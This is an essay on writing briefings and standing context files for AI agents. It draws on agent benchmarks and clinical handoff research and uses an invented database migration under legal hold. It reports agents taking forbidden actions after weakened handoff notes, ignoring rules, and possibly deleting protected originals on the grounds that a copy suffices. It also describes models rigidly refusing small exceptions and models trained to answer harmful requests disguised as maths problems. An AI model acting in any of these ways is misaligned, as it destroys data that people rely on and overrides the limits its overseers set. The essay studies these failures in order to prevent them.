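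Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that questions the user can't answer harm the agent's performance by filling the context with useless text. Their evidence is that the agent solved only 24.4 percent of tasks when the questions came from a version of the small model trained without a reward for answerable questions. But the agent solved 29.6 percent with questions from GPT-5 Nano, a smaller relative of GPT-5, and those were just as unlikely to be answerable. Unanswerable questions may therefore do harm, but something else probably contributed to the 24.4 percent result.

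### Four kinds of missing information

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work than software issues. It contains 285 incomplete tasks, made by removing information from tasks in three benchmarks, and sorts the gaps into four kinds: goal, constraint, input and context. MCP-Atlas tests the use of many software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of code repairs.

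The table gives results for GPT-5.2, one of five models in the study. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing | What the agent doesn't know | Example | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
| :- | :- | :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Nothing | – | – | 100% | 62% | 88% |
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary." For whom, and how long? | 48% | 32% | 61% |
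| Constraint | Which rules, limits or methods apply | "Book a reasonable flight." On what budget? | 33% | 47% | 66% |
| Input | Which file, system or data to use | "Use the latest dataset." Where is it? | 35% | 32% | 78% |
| Context | Local terms, customs and background | "Send the report to the team." Which team? | 75% | – | 83% |

The most harmful omission was a missing constraint on MCP-Atlas but a missing goal on SWE-Bench Pro. Missing context appears to do the least harm, but only about a dozen of the MCP-Atlas tasks lacked it. Pu and colleagues selected tasks so that a set share had serious gaps, so the percentages don't show how much harm an ordinary careless omission would do.

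Their method of sorting gaps by seriousness is more useful for someone writing a briefing. They ran each incomplete task several times and looked at how the attempts ended:

- The gap was outcome-critical if every attempt failed.
- It was divergent if at least one attempt succeeded but the outcomes differed.
- It was benign if the agent reliably worked out the missing information and succeeded.

In the office tasks, the researchers deleted details from 233 prompts. The gap was outcome-critical in 146 prompts, divergent in 54 and benign in 15. They expected these details to matter, so a random sentence would probably be easier to do without.

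The remaining 18 prompts had become different tasks. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request for all users between 18 and 34. Without the ages, it becomes a request for all users, which is clear but leads to the wrong answer. They removed such cases from the benchmark because they wanted to study tasks with a noticeable gap.

But forgetting to mention the legal hold creates this kind of task. "Move all forty tables and delete the originals" is a complete instruction, so the agent has no reason to ask whether one of the tables is an exception. The benchmark's results on how well agents recover by asking questions therefore give little reassurance about this omission, which would do the most damage. Newer models may fill in more gaps than the ones in this study, but they would not fill in the missing legal hold.

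Describing a detail vaguely can be worse than leaving it out. Pu and colleagues compared three ways of hiding the same details from Gemini 3 Flash in the office tasks. The model solved 29.6 percent of the tasks when the detail was absent, 27.5 percent when a generic phrase such as "an appropriate color" replaced it, and 19.2 percent when the wording was vague, such as "the file". They suggest that an agent tends to respond to a vague phrase with a confident guess, but notices a missing detail more easily. This comparison covered one model and one set of tasks, but people who write briefings use vague phrases constantly, often because they themselves know which file they mean.

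### Why more text is not better

If missing information does so much damage, the obvious remedy is to write everything down once, in a context file that the agent reads every time. More than 60,000 public code repositories (folders that hold a software project's code and its history) contain such a file.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether context files work. They ran four combinations of agent and model on 300 established repair tasks and on 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written a context file. The agents worked with no context file, with one generated by a language model, or, on the new tasks only, with the developers' own.

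Generated files lowered success by 0.5 percentage points on the established tasks and by 2 points on the new ones. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. Chance could explain each of these changes, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Both kinds of file more clearly raised the cost of each task, the generated ones by 20 to 23 percent and the developers' by up to 19 percent.

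The agents paid attention to the files, running more tests, searching more widely and using the tools that the files named. They used uv, a program that manages Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. The least useful part was the project overview, which many developers include and which appeared in nearly all the files generated by three of the four models. Agents could find their way around a project by looking, and those with an overview took about as many steps to reach a relevant file as those without one.

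This study probably understates what a good context file can do. For the new tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model write detailed descriptions with the expected behaviour and exact specifications, because many of the original descriptions were too thin to test. That left little for a context file to add. The tests also checked only whether the program worked, so the score doesn't rise when an agent follows the style a developer's file asks for, even though the result is better for the developer.

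In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested two newer agents on 17 tasks from three projects, in a smaller experiment with 288 scored runs. The agents worked with no context file, with the whole file in every prompt, or with a set of topic pages to consult when needed. Claude Code solved the task in 53 percent of its runs with no file and 56 percent with either form of context. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, solved it in 59 percent with no file, 57 percent with the whole file and 53 percent with the topic pages.

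Khatri found no measurable effect on correctness, but the experiment could easily have missed one. Khatri calculated that it had only a 57 percent chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take at least 120 tasks.

The failed runs are more informative. Khatri examined the near misses, in which only a few tests failed, and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. In one, the program should have renewed a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri classes this as a wrong design choice, and no general guide to the project would have prevented it. But one sentence in the task prompt, "renew the token before it expires", might have. Pu and colleagues would call its absence a missing constraint. Khatri leaves open whether context written for a specific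 task would help.

One project's file did change how an agent worked. It warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without the warning and 2.4 times when the file was in every prompt. The average attempt fell from 45 minutes to 34. Khatri noticed this only afterwards, in five tasks, so it's only a promising hint. But the warning suits such a file because it is short, it applies to every task on the project, and an agent without it would have to waste 20 minutes finding out how long the tests take.

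### Dividing content between the standing file and the task briefing

These results make sense if specific information about the task matters much more than general information about the project. Removing the task details cut success by nearly half, while adding general guidance hardly changed it. The comparison is indirect because the studies used different agents and tasks, but it suggests writing the task briefing first and keeping the standing file small.

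Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the file to instructions that agents need and that the project's ordinary documentation lacks. For instance, the file could name an unusual tool or a convention that no one could guess from the code. The migration adds another reason to use the standing file, because ordinary helper agents also receive its rules.

The file's contents must also stay accurate. Neither Gloaguen and colleagues nor Khatri tested outdated files, but the uv result shows why they are dangerous. Agents tend to follow the file's instructions, and an outdated one looks the same as a current one.

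Suppose the company's file states that tables under legal hold have names ending in "_hold", but staff stopped naming them that way last year. An agent that reads this will check the complaints table, see no such suffix and conclude that it may delete the contents. The outdated line gives the agent false evidence that the table is safe, whereas without it the agent would only have lacked information about holds.

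An outdated prohibition does less harm than an outdated permission. If the file still lists a hold that the legal department lifted in March, the agent leaves one table alone unnecessarily and someone moves it on Monday. This is a reason to be stricter about old permissions than about old prohibitions.

Hospitals have the same trouble with written sign-outs. Arora and colleagues point out that the sheet is hard to keep up to date because a patient's condition changes daily. Doctors also use it as their own running to-do list. One complained that it was hard to see the current situation because "there is so much extra information on it". A standing file that grows by a line after every mishap can become just as cluttered.

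A reference to information usually stays accurate longer than a copy of it. The standing file could include an instruction to check the legal department's current list of holds before deleting any table, along with the list's location. The list would stay with the people who update it. In the invented case no such list exists, so the engineer has to put the hold in the task prompt and tell the agent to repeat it to every helper.

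### What goes into the migration briefing

Pu and colleagues had a language model score each piece of information in a task on two questions. Criticality measures whether the task would fail if the agent got this wrong, and guessability whether the agent could recover the information without help. Both scores are 0, 0.5 or 1, and they combine into a priority:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

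An engineer can use the same formula as a rough filter. Information scores high only if it matters and the agent can't find it. The scores below are illustrative judgments about the invented migration.

| Information | Criticality | Guessability | Priority | Where it belongs |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | :- |
| The complaints table is under legal hold | 1 | 0 | 1 | Top of the briefing |
| The job is finished when the other 39 tables have moved | 1 | 0 | 1 | Briefing |
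| Sales staff log in at 8 a.m. on Monday | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Briefing |
| A copy matches only if every value is the same, not just the number of rows | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Briefing |
| The company has its own script for comparing tables | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Standing file, if every migration uses it |
| Names, columns and sizes of the forty tables | 1 | 1 | 0 | Nowhere; the agent can query the database |
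| How the company chose the new database | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nowhere |

The last two rows both score zero, for opposite reasons. The agent needs to know the tables to do the job, but it can get a more reliable list by running a query than the engineer could type. It can't find out how the company chose the database, but it doesn't need that history.

Guessability is the harder score to get right because the engineer already knows the fact, and people tend to overestimate how much of what they know others will pick up. The engineer can check the score by asking exactly where the agent would find the fact. The agent has nowhere to find out about the hold, so the hold's guessability is zero, however well known it is in the office.

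The formula also caps criticality at 1, so a botched copy that someone can repeat on Monday scores the same as evidence that nobody can restore. The engineer therefore needs to rank the top items by how permanent the damage would be, which is the role of severity in I-PASS. The briefing could open with "Thirty-nine of these tables are routine. The complaints table is under legal hold, so leave it exactly as it is." The opening is also a good position because, in earlier research that Khatri cites, language models often underused material in the middle of a long prompt.

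Once the hold is in the briefing, the goal has to change too, because the company can't switch off the old server while the complaints table is still on it. If the prompt still tells the agent to empty the server by Monday, the agent can reach that goal only by deleting the table it was told to protect. The new goal has to be to clear the other 39 tables from the old server and leave it on.

The engineer can leave out a general description of the database, the mailbox with several thousand messages, and advice that any competent agent would follow anyway. The engineer should also omit "Be careful with sensitive tables", because the agent would have to guess which tables are sensitive and might well choose the ones with credit card numbers.

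## Giving reasons as well as a task list

A day doctor might write on the sign-out, "Check the potassium at midnight." The night doctor can do this without knowing anything else about the patient. A longer version might be, "Check the potassium at midnight. She had a big dose of a diuretic this afternoon, which can lower it, and low potassium could set off her irregular heartbeat again. If it's under 3.5, replace it."

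The longer version helps in situations the day doctor never mentioned. If the laboratory loses the sample, the night doctor knows it's worth waking the patient to take another. If the nurses never gave the diuretic, the potassium check matters less. If the patient's heart rhythm becomes irregular at eleven, the doctor will think of potassium without waiting for midnight. A doctor with only the short version could find most of this in the chart, but would first have to suspect there was something to look for.

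The last sentence of the longer version tells the night doctor what the result should change. Any doctor would probably treat a low potassium without being told, but other results are harder to act on. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* recommends stating what is pending, why it matters and who should act. Its example improves on "CT abdomen pending" by adding that the scan is meant to rule out an infected, blocked kidney, and that the team should call the urologists if it shows a blockage. This is the reviewer's own suggestion, not a trial result.

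### How often the reason gets through

In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) separately interviewed interns (first-year doctors) who sent and received handoffs at a children's hospital in Chicago. For each patient, the sender predicted which pieces of information the receiver would name as most important, and the reason behind each one. The receiver then listed the most important pieces and gave reasons for them. The researchers held 52 interviews about 72 patients, and the interns could look at the written handoff as they answered.

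UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010) reports that the most important piece of information did not get through for 60 percent of patients, although the sender believed it had. Sender and receiver both rated their handoffs highly, but they disagreed about the reasons for 60 percent of the items. Receivers often did not understand why a patient was taking a particular drug, or why someone should contact the patient's regular doctor.

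The interns worked in better conditions than many hospitals offer, with a room set aside for handoffs and supervision from more experienced doctors. Chang and colleagues attribute the failures to speakers' general tendency to start from what they know and overestimate how much the listener has understood.

The first result could mean that the interns often forgot to mention the main point, or that the receivers heard it but considered something else more important. Similarly, the disagreement about reasons could have arisen because the sender never gave the reason, or because the receiver misunderstood it or worked out a different one from the notes.

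The study measured agreement, not what happened to patients afterwards, so it can't show whether any of this harmed them. A patient whose doctor checks the potassium for the wrong reason still gets the check. The study also covered only 72 patients at one hospital, far too few to detect an effect on injuries.

Chang and colleagues found that jobs were communicated successfully 65 percent of the time and guidance about what might happen 69 percent, but plain facts only 38 percent. A reason is usually a plain fact, so it may be more likely to get through if the sender attaches it to a job. "She has an irregular heartbeat" is easier to miss in the middle of a patient summary than in the line about potassium. Chang and colleagues did not test this, but *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs* reports a similar view from nurses who look after patients waking from surgery. They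 valued handoffs built around the patient's problems and what to expect next, and complained about others that recited data without context.

### What else a reason passes on

When a sender explains a task, the receiver also learns how the sender sees the patient, and the sender may be unfair or mistaken.

Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024), in *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, started from six real handoffs in which a doctor had used biased language about a Black patient. They wrote a neutral version of each and recorded both. Then 169 residents and medical students each listened to three handoffs, randomly assigned to hear the biased or the neutral recording. The recordings did not state the patients' race.

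One patient had bunions and rated his pain ten out of ten. In the biased version, the sender argues that the pain can't be real, because the man doesn't react to a tap on the foot when he's looking away, and tells the receiver to do nothing about it. In the neutral version, the sender also doubts that bunions could hurt so much, but describes the painkillers as something to try for now "to see if that helps". Both senders give a reason for not doing more, but only the neutral one leaves the receiver free to discover that the reason was wrong.

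After each recording, the participants answered one question about a clinical detail. They got 88 percent right after biased handoffs and 92 percent after neutral ones, a difference that chance could explain. The gap was wider and statistically significant for handoffs that blamed the patient or the family, at 77 versus 93 percent. Participants also viewed adult patients less positively after biased handoffs, rating them 25.9 on a scale from 9 to 45, compared with 28.5 after neutral ones. When participants listed their main takeaways, they included a biased or subjective remark 53 percent of the time after a biased handoff and 14 percent after a neutral one.

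Wesevich and colleagues did not measure how the participants would have treated these patients, although they cite an earlier experiment that linked biased notes to less aggressive pain treatment. Only 23 percent of the people they invited took part. The biased recordings were also 16 seconds longer on average and sometimes more colloquial, and these differences alone could have affected recall.

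The experiment compared two ways of explaining, so it doesn't support leaving explanations out. The neutral version for a woman with diabetes still includes the fact that she halved her dose after symptoms of low blood sugar, but omits the complaint that she "never actually checked her blood glucose". The night doctor needs to know about the halved dose to understand her blood sugar, but doesn't need the sender's opinion of her.

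A mistaken reason can be harder to spot than an unkind one. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* describes diagnostic momentum, in which a provisional diagnosis gains acceptance as the patient moves from team to team, without further evidence for it. A patient admitted with "gastritis" may be having a heart attack, and one admitted with "anxiety" may have a blood clot in the lungs. Because the diagnosis is the reason for nearly every task on the list, each task seems to confirm it. *Cognitive Errors and Risks Associated with Provider Handoffs* discusses the same danger when a single doctor accepts an inherited diagnosis of migraine, and advises considering the three most dangerous and the three most common explanations before settling on one.

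Experiments on whether a handoff can mislead a doctor in this way are small, and their results conflict. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, the framing of a case affected whether the 39 participants named a certain diagnosis and how early they thought of it. The study did not use handoffs, but it suggests testing the effect at sign-out next.

*The impact of the framing effect on performance* (Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan, 2025) simulated a handoff in which 34 doctors took over an anaesthetized patient whose breathing tube then became blocked by a plug of mucus. Half had read that the patient was healthy, and half that he had poorly controlled asthma, which would suggest a different cause for the breathing problem. The median time to the correct diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups.

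This is weaker evidence against a framing effect than it seems. The simulation ended 240 seconds after the patient's oxygen level began to fall, so both medians are the time limit. At least half of each group ran out of time, so a delay caused by the misleading handoff would have been hard to measure. Nine of the 17 doctors in the asthma group considered the correct diagnosis, compared with 12 of 17 in the other group, but the groups were small enough that chance could explain the difference.

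*Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* recommends passing on the doubt along with the diagnosis. Instead of "anxiety", the sender could write that the patient seems panicky, but her heart is still racing and nobody has ruled out a clot. A person briefing an agent can likewise separate what they have checked from what they assume. Writing "The old server is slow, probably because of the disk" rather than "Replace the disk, which is making the server slow" invites the agent to test the disk. The same problem arises when an agent takes over another agent's conclusions and half-finished work.

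### Whether agents obey explained rules more often

*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents comply more consistently when they consult the rules in their own reasoning before each important action than when something outside the agent enforces them. The argument draws partly on organisational research showing that employees who have internalised a rule tend to follow it even when nobody is watching. If that carries over to agents, stating a reason might help, because it gives the agent more to reason with. But an agent reads its rules afresh in each session, as the paper acknowledges, so it may not respond to a reason as an employee would.

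In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents follow a rule more often when given a reason for it. They took 86 programming tasks from ten projects that already had a standing context file and added one rule as the last line of each file. The rule required the agent to put a short marker comment in every Python function it added or changed. They worded the rule in four ways and tried each version with four combinations of model and tool, three times per task. A session counted as compliant only if every such function had its marker.

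The Claude models ran in Claude Code. The other two models, which anyone can download, ran in a different coding tool called qwen-code.

| Wording | Rule, shortened | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
| :- | :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Direct | "Mark every function you change." | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| With a reason | "Mark every function you change, because our audit system uses the marker." | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
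| Conditional | "If you change a function, mark it." | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Prohibition | "Never change a function without marking it." | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because the explained rule repeats the direct one word for word and then adds the reason. Adding the reason made no difference to compliance on Claude Opus 5 and lowered it by 22 percentage points on Claude Sonnet 5. It tripled compliance on gpt-oss-120b, although that agent still broke the rule in about four out of five sessions. Qwen3-Coder-Next ignored the rule in every wording Tsuchida and colleagues tried.

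Tsuchida and colleagues don't explain why the same clause helped one model and hurt another. Perhaps Sonnet 5 treated a marker for the audit system as outside its own task, while the extra words made the rule more prominent for gpt-oss-120b, but this is a guess. The experiment used only one reason, and a reason with more at stake might have had a different effect. The results do show that adding a reason doesn't reliably make agents more obedient.

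The conditional rule did worse than both the direct rule and the explained rule in all three combinations where wording mattered. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that the agent overlooks a conditional rule more easily because it first has to judge whether its own action meets the condition. The condition was unnecessary here, since the direct rule covers exactly the same functions. It is harder to remove the condition from a contingency plan, because the event may never happen.

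The low scores for the prohibition are weak evidence about real prohibitions. "Never change a function without marking it" in effect tells the agent to mark every function it changes, so the agent breaks the rule by forgetting. An agent that forgets a legal hold on a table may also break it, but it complies as long as it leaves the table alone.

Tsuchida and colleagues also tried only one sentence per style, so the particular sentence may explain some of the differences. The 86 tasks came from just ten projects, and tasks from the same project share a context file and much of their code, so the results are less certain than they look.

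### When the rule doesn't fit the case

The marker experiment tests whether an agent obeys a rule in a situation its author foresaw. The rule already specifies what to do with every function, so the agent only has to remember it, and knowing about the audit system doesn't change the right action. The reason for the potassium check, by contrast, was most useful when the laboratory lost the sample, which the day doctor had not foreseen.

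Something similar could happen in the weekend migration if one of the other 39 tables turns out to contain scanned letters that customers sent with their complaints. If the agent has only been told not to touch the complaints table, it will copy the letters and delete the originals. If it has also been told that the complaints may be needed as evidence in a lawsuit, it has reason to suspect that the letters are evidence too, and can leave them alone until Monday.

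In the closest experiments on such cases, models make a judgment rather than carry out a task. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, described rules along with their purposes, then presented situations in which a rule's wording and purpose conflict. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs so that noisy pets won't disturb the customers. One guest brings a well-behaved service dog, which violates the rule's wording but not its purpose. Another brings a squawking parrot, which the wording allows even though it disturbs the customers. Participants rated how far they agreed that each guest broke the rule.

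In the first experiment, both the wording and the purpose affected the answers of the 115 people and all four models. To check that the models weren't repeating published examples, Nunes and colleagues wrote new stories after the cutoff date of the models' training data. Both factors still affected the models' answers, though the wording had less effect in the new stories than in the old ones, as it did for people. Across five experiments with 13 models, the purpose also continued to affect answers when the researchers changed the system prompt and the answer scale.

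Models can therefore use a purpose when they are given one. But every story stated the purpose, so the experiments can't show how much worse the models would have done without it. Rating a guest with a parrot is also easier than noticing, in the middle of a long job, that the purpose of a rule about another table covers some scanned letters.

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) gave models policies without explaining them. In one scenario, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to spend more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. In the study, 92.3 percent of people bought it. The models, from 2024 and 2025, almost never made exceptions in this scenario or in most of the others.

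When the researchers told GPT-4o to judge by the consequences, it still refused to buy the flour because the friend might be upset about the extra cent. The friend had not explained the $10 limit, so GPT-4o assumed a reason that supported it. Refusing would be sensible if $10 was all the money the friend had, but a cent would not matter if the friend only wanted to avoid being overcharged.

DiSorbo and colleagues tried three remedies, none of which supplied the reason behind the policy. Asking the model to apply an ethical theory failed, and asking it to reason step by step helped only slightly. Training it further on people's decisions worked much better when the examples included the people's explanations. With 50 such examples, OpenAI's models also made more human-like decisions in unrelated scenarios.

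People's flexibility with rules is a debatable standard for an agent that can delete data. Few people would mind an agent overspending by a cent, but a company wouldn't want it to be as flexible about a legal hold. Strictness also gives no protection when a rule doesn't address a case, just as the instruction about the complaints table doesn't mention the letters. The agent's behavior then depends on how broadly it reads the rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that five models tended to read rules broadly by default, but that the tendency varied with the model and the rule. For many of the 56 rules, the models did not all agree on whether a given response complied.

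Together, these studies make it plausible that a stated reason helps most when the rule doesn't fit the situation. But they used different models and tasks, and none tested the same agent in the same unexpected situation with and without the reason. A company could run that test on its own agents with a practice database and a table of scanned letters.

Giving the reason could also make things worse, because an agent could use it to justify an exception that the rule alone wouldn't support. An agent that knows the hold protects evidence might conclude that a perfect copy protects it just as well, and delete the original.

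### Explained principles in training

Two leading developers now use explanations to shape their models' general behaviour. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that mostly explains why they should act in certain ways but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. The company is also exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter.

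These documents concern training, which changes the model over a very large number of examples. A reason in a briefing appears once in the model's input and is gone when the session ends. Evidence that giving reasons helps in training is therefore weak evidence that it helps in a briefing.

Even in training, explanations have had mixed results. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) summarizes two earlier studies that favour them. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching a model the values behind good behaviour can help it behave well in new situations. Li and colleagues found that explanations made a model less likely to reinterpret its rules to excuse breaking them.

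Khursheed and colleagues then tested whether rules withstand pressure better when they come with reasons. They trained three versions of a small model, each on a different constitution containing the same five rules. One constitution gave no reasons, another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from one of the five, loyalty to America. They then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests reworded as maths problems. All three learned to do so at similar rates and differed little in tests of dishonesty and other misconduct.

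The reasons in this experiment were rather contrived. The models were supposed to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. A more direct reason might have held up better. The researchers also rewarded the models for breaking the rules, which does not happen in an ordinary briefing.

### Reasons in the migration briefing

The engineer doesn't need to explain every line. If the company wants a certain date format in its log files, a direct instruction is enough, and the results for Claude Sonnet 5 suggest that adding a reason could do harm. A reason is more useful where something unexpected could happen and a wrong guess would be hard to undo, as with the legal hold.

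A brief that gives the reason still needs to name the table. "Protect anything the lawyers need" states a purpose but doesn't identify a target. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) studied vague instructions for running and deploying software, and found that unclear targets were the main cause of agents acting on the wrong object or on too many objects. Vague wording about the purpose did less damage, because agents could recover from it when there was only one possible target.

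A good line for the briefing would therefore state the rule first, then give the reason and address the obvious workaround: "Leave the complaints table exactly as it is. It's under legal hold because a lawsuit may need these records as evidence. The hold covers the originals, so a perfect copy doesn't make it safe to delete them." The engineer should also state any doubt. If nobody has checked the other tables for related material, "I think the other 39 are unaffected, but I haven't looked inside them" is more accurate than calling them routine, and it gives the agent a reason to stop when it finds the letters.

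Some reasons belong in a lasting record instead of a single briefing. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026), a position paper, points out that a more capable agent can infer more from a program's code, but can't infer a decision that left no trace or know that a decision it does infer has since been reversed. Software teams sometimes keep short notes, called decision records, of a decision and the reasons for it. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* warns about old diagnoses that nobody questions, and an old decision record can do similar damage. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a document describing a program's intended structure helped a model write code that fitted that structure, but adds that such guidance has to be correct.

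A recorded reason at least makes an outdated rule easier to recognize. "Never touch the complaints table" could stay in a standing context file for years after the lawsuit ends, because readers can't tell from the rule when it might stop applying. If the file also names the lawsuit, an engineer who hears that the case has closed knows to ask the legal department whether the hold on the table is still in force. An agent that learns this should report it and leave the table alone, since only the legal department can lift the hold.

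## Stating limits, stop conditions and contingency plans

Much of what happens at night is foreseeable, so the sender can leave instructions for it and give reasons to help the receiver with the rest. Borowitz, Waggoner-Fountain and colleagues (2008), in *Adequacy of information transferred at resident sign-out (inhospital handover of care)*, surveyed doctors on a children's ward straight after their nights on call and received 158 of a possible 196 replies. On 49 of the 158 nights reported (31 percent), something happened that the doctor was not adequately prepared for. On 40 of those 49 nights, the sign-out had lacked information that would have helped, and on 33 of those 40, the day doctor could have anticipated the situation and discussed it.

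On about one night in five, a foreseeable event caught the doctor unprepared. These nights were not significantly busier than the others and had no more admissions or transfers to intensive care. Whether the doctor had looked after the patient before also made no significant difference. This suggests that the sign-out was at fault, not the difficulty of the night, although the study covered only one ward, and an event is easier to call foreseeable once it has happened.

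In the remaining 16 of the 49 cases, the day doctor either could not have known what to warn about or could not have helped by being more thorough. Even a sender who thinks of everything foreseeable may miss about a third of the surprises, so the receiver also needs a general instruction for events nobody predicted.

In *Controlled trial to improve resident sign-out in a medical intensive care unit*, Nanchal, Aebly and colleagues (2017) compared the usual sign-out with a written template designed for intensive care. Night doctors felt underprepared for something on 36 percent of nights with the usual sign-out and 4 percent with the template. They reported unexpected events on 37 percent of nights with the usual sign-out and 19 percent with the template. The template apparently left some events unexpected but made them easier to deal with.

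The percentages are based on only about 130 nights, though, and the doctors judged their own preparedness while knowing which kind of sign-out they had received. The trial also tested the template as a whole, so it can't show how much the advance guidance contributed.

A covering doctor rarely depends on the sign-out alone. *Nighttime clinical encounters* reports that residents used the handoff tool as a source of information in 27.7 percent of encounters, and the nurse or the chart in 94.4 percent. A nurse who has been with the patient all evening can often make up for a missing instruction, but the agent in the weekend migration has no one comparable to ask.

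### Trigger, action and threshold for calling

A usable contingency plan contains a trigger event that the receiver can recognise without knowing the patient, an action to take in response, and a threshold at which the receiver should stop handling the problem alone and call someone.

The instruction "If she needs more than four litres of oxygen, get a chest X-ray and call intensive care" has all three, with four litres as both trigger and threshold. Sometimes the two need to differ, so a day doctor might write, "If her temperature goes above 38.5, take blood cultures. If her blood pressure drops as well, call the senior physician." The night doctor can then handle a simple fever without calling the senior physician.

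A handoff for the same patient that says "Keep an eye on her breathing and let someone know if she gets worse" leaves the night doctor to decide how much worse she must get before calling, and whom to call. An experienced colleague may decide well, but a doctor on the first night in a new hospital might call too late or call about everything.

Even a hospital's official guidelines may leave unclear when a resident should contact a supervisor. Medical Xpress (2015) describes one children's hospital's guidelines on communication between residents and supervisors as "quite general" before researchers studied the matter, although they were available in the residency manual and online. "Ask if you're unsure" is equally general advice for an agent, and it doesn't help an agent that is confident but wrong.

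An agent's contingency plans also have to account for who can answer at that hour and what the agent should do while it waits. The plans below for the migration assume that the company has an engineer on call at weekends who can repair a server but can't lift the legal hold.

| Trigger | Action | Threshold for calling |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A copy differs from the original in any value | Keep the original and copy the table once more | Don't call. If the second copy differs too, skip the table and report it on Monday. |
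| Three tables in a row fail the comparison | Stop copying and delete nothing more | Call the engineer on call at any hour |
| The new server's disk is 90 percent full | Stop copying. Don't delete anything to make room. | Call after 8 a.m. |
| It is 6 a.m. on Monday and some tables are unfinished | Start no new tables, and list the finished ones | Send the list to the engineer in charge |
| Anything else happens that could destroy data | Leave the originals alone and continue with unaffected tables | Call at any hour if every table is affected |

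The first two rows have different stop conditions because one failed copy is probably caused by a problem with that table, while three consecutive failures suggest a problem with the method. If the briefing contained only "Stop if a copy fails", the agent might sit idle from Friday night to Monday because of one damaged record. With no stop condition, it might repeat the same mistake on every table.

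In the third row, "Don't delete anything to make room" rules out the obvious workaround for a full disk, which an agent trying to finish by Monday has good reason to use. The engineer can find such workarounds by asking what a hard-working stranger would try next.

The last row covers events that nobody foresaw. These can't be listed in advance, so the row has to refer to the kind of damage that would be hard to undo.

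Tsuchida and colleagues found that agents followed a conditional rule less often than a direct one, so it seems safer to make the check unconditional and only the response conditional. For example, the instruction "Compare every value after each copy and write the result in the log" applies to every table. The agent then already has a result when it reaches the instruction that begins "if they differ". Nobody has tested whether this helps, but it adds little work.

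### How a blocker turns into a remark

The legal hold forbids an action from the moment the agent starts, whereas a contingency plan may never be used. Even if the engineer states the hold clearly, the agent can fail to pass it on when it later briefs a helper in its own words.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested what happens to a blocker in such a handoff. They invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log, and gave each one an unmet condition. In one task, someone wants to send a vendor summary outside the company before a deadline. The company requires a security review first, and the approval is missing. The task then goes through three steps, each with a language model:

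1. A reviewer sees the full record and identifies the blocker. Nobody may send the summary yet, but it is permissible to request approval.
2. A writer turns this into a handoff note. The note still mentions the approval, but now describes it as a formality to complete afterwards.
3. An executor reads the note and the task but not the full policy, and chooses an action from a list. It acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary.

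The executor therefore knew that the approval was missing, but didn't know that this ruled out sending. Someone who checked only whether the note mentioned the approval would have found nothing wrong.

The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, so the errors arose later. Sun and colleagues varied how the writer handled the blocker. They counted it as weakened if the note turned it into a caveat, put it off, or left out parts the next agent would need. The invented example lines in the table apply each kind of note to the legal hold.

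| Kind of note | Example | Blockers weakened | Forbidden actions |
| :- | :- | -: | -: |
| Complete blocker | "Don't delete the complaints table until legal clears it in writing." | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened, with its structure kept | "Complaints: stop. Needs written clearance from legal. Skip it for now." | 27.8% | 0% |
| Similar case as a precedent | "Legal cleared a table like this one in March." | 38.3% | 24.2% |
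| Blocker fitted into a plan | "Finish all forty by Monday, and note the legal question as you go." | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated summaries | "Complaints table: legal question open." | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated reassurance | "Everyone agrees that this table is low-risk." | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Deferral to someone else | "Whoever does the clean-up should check with legal." | 76.7% | 60.8% |

Deferral led to by far the most forbidden actions, about twice as many as repeated summaries, even though repeated summaries weakened more of the blockers. Perhaps a summary that has lost its details still leaves the executor with an open question, while a deferral suggests that the question is already being handled. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of note come from different parts of the experiment.

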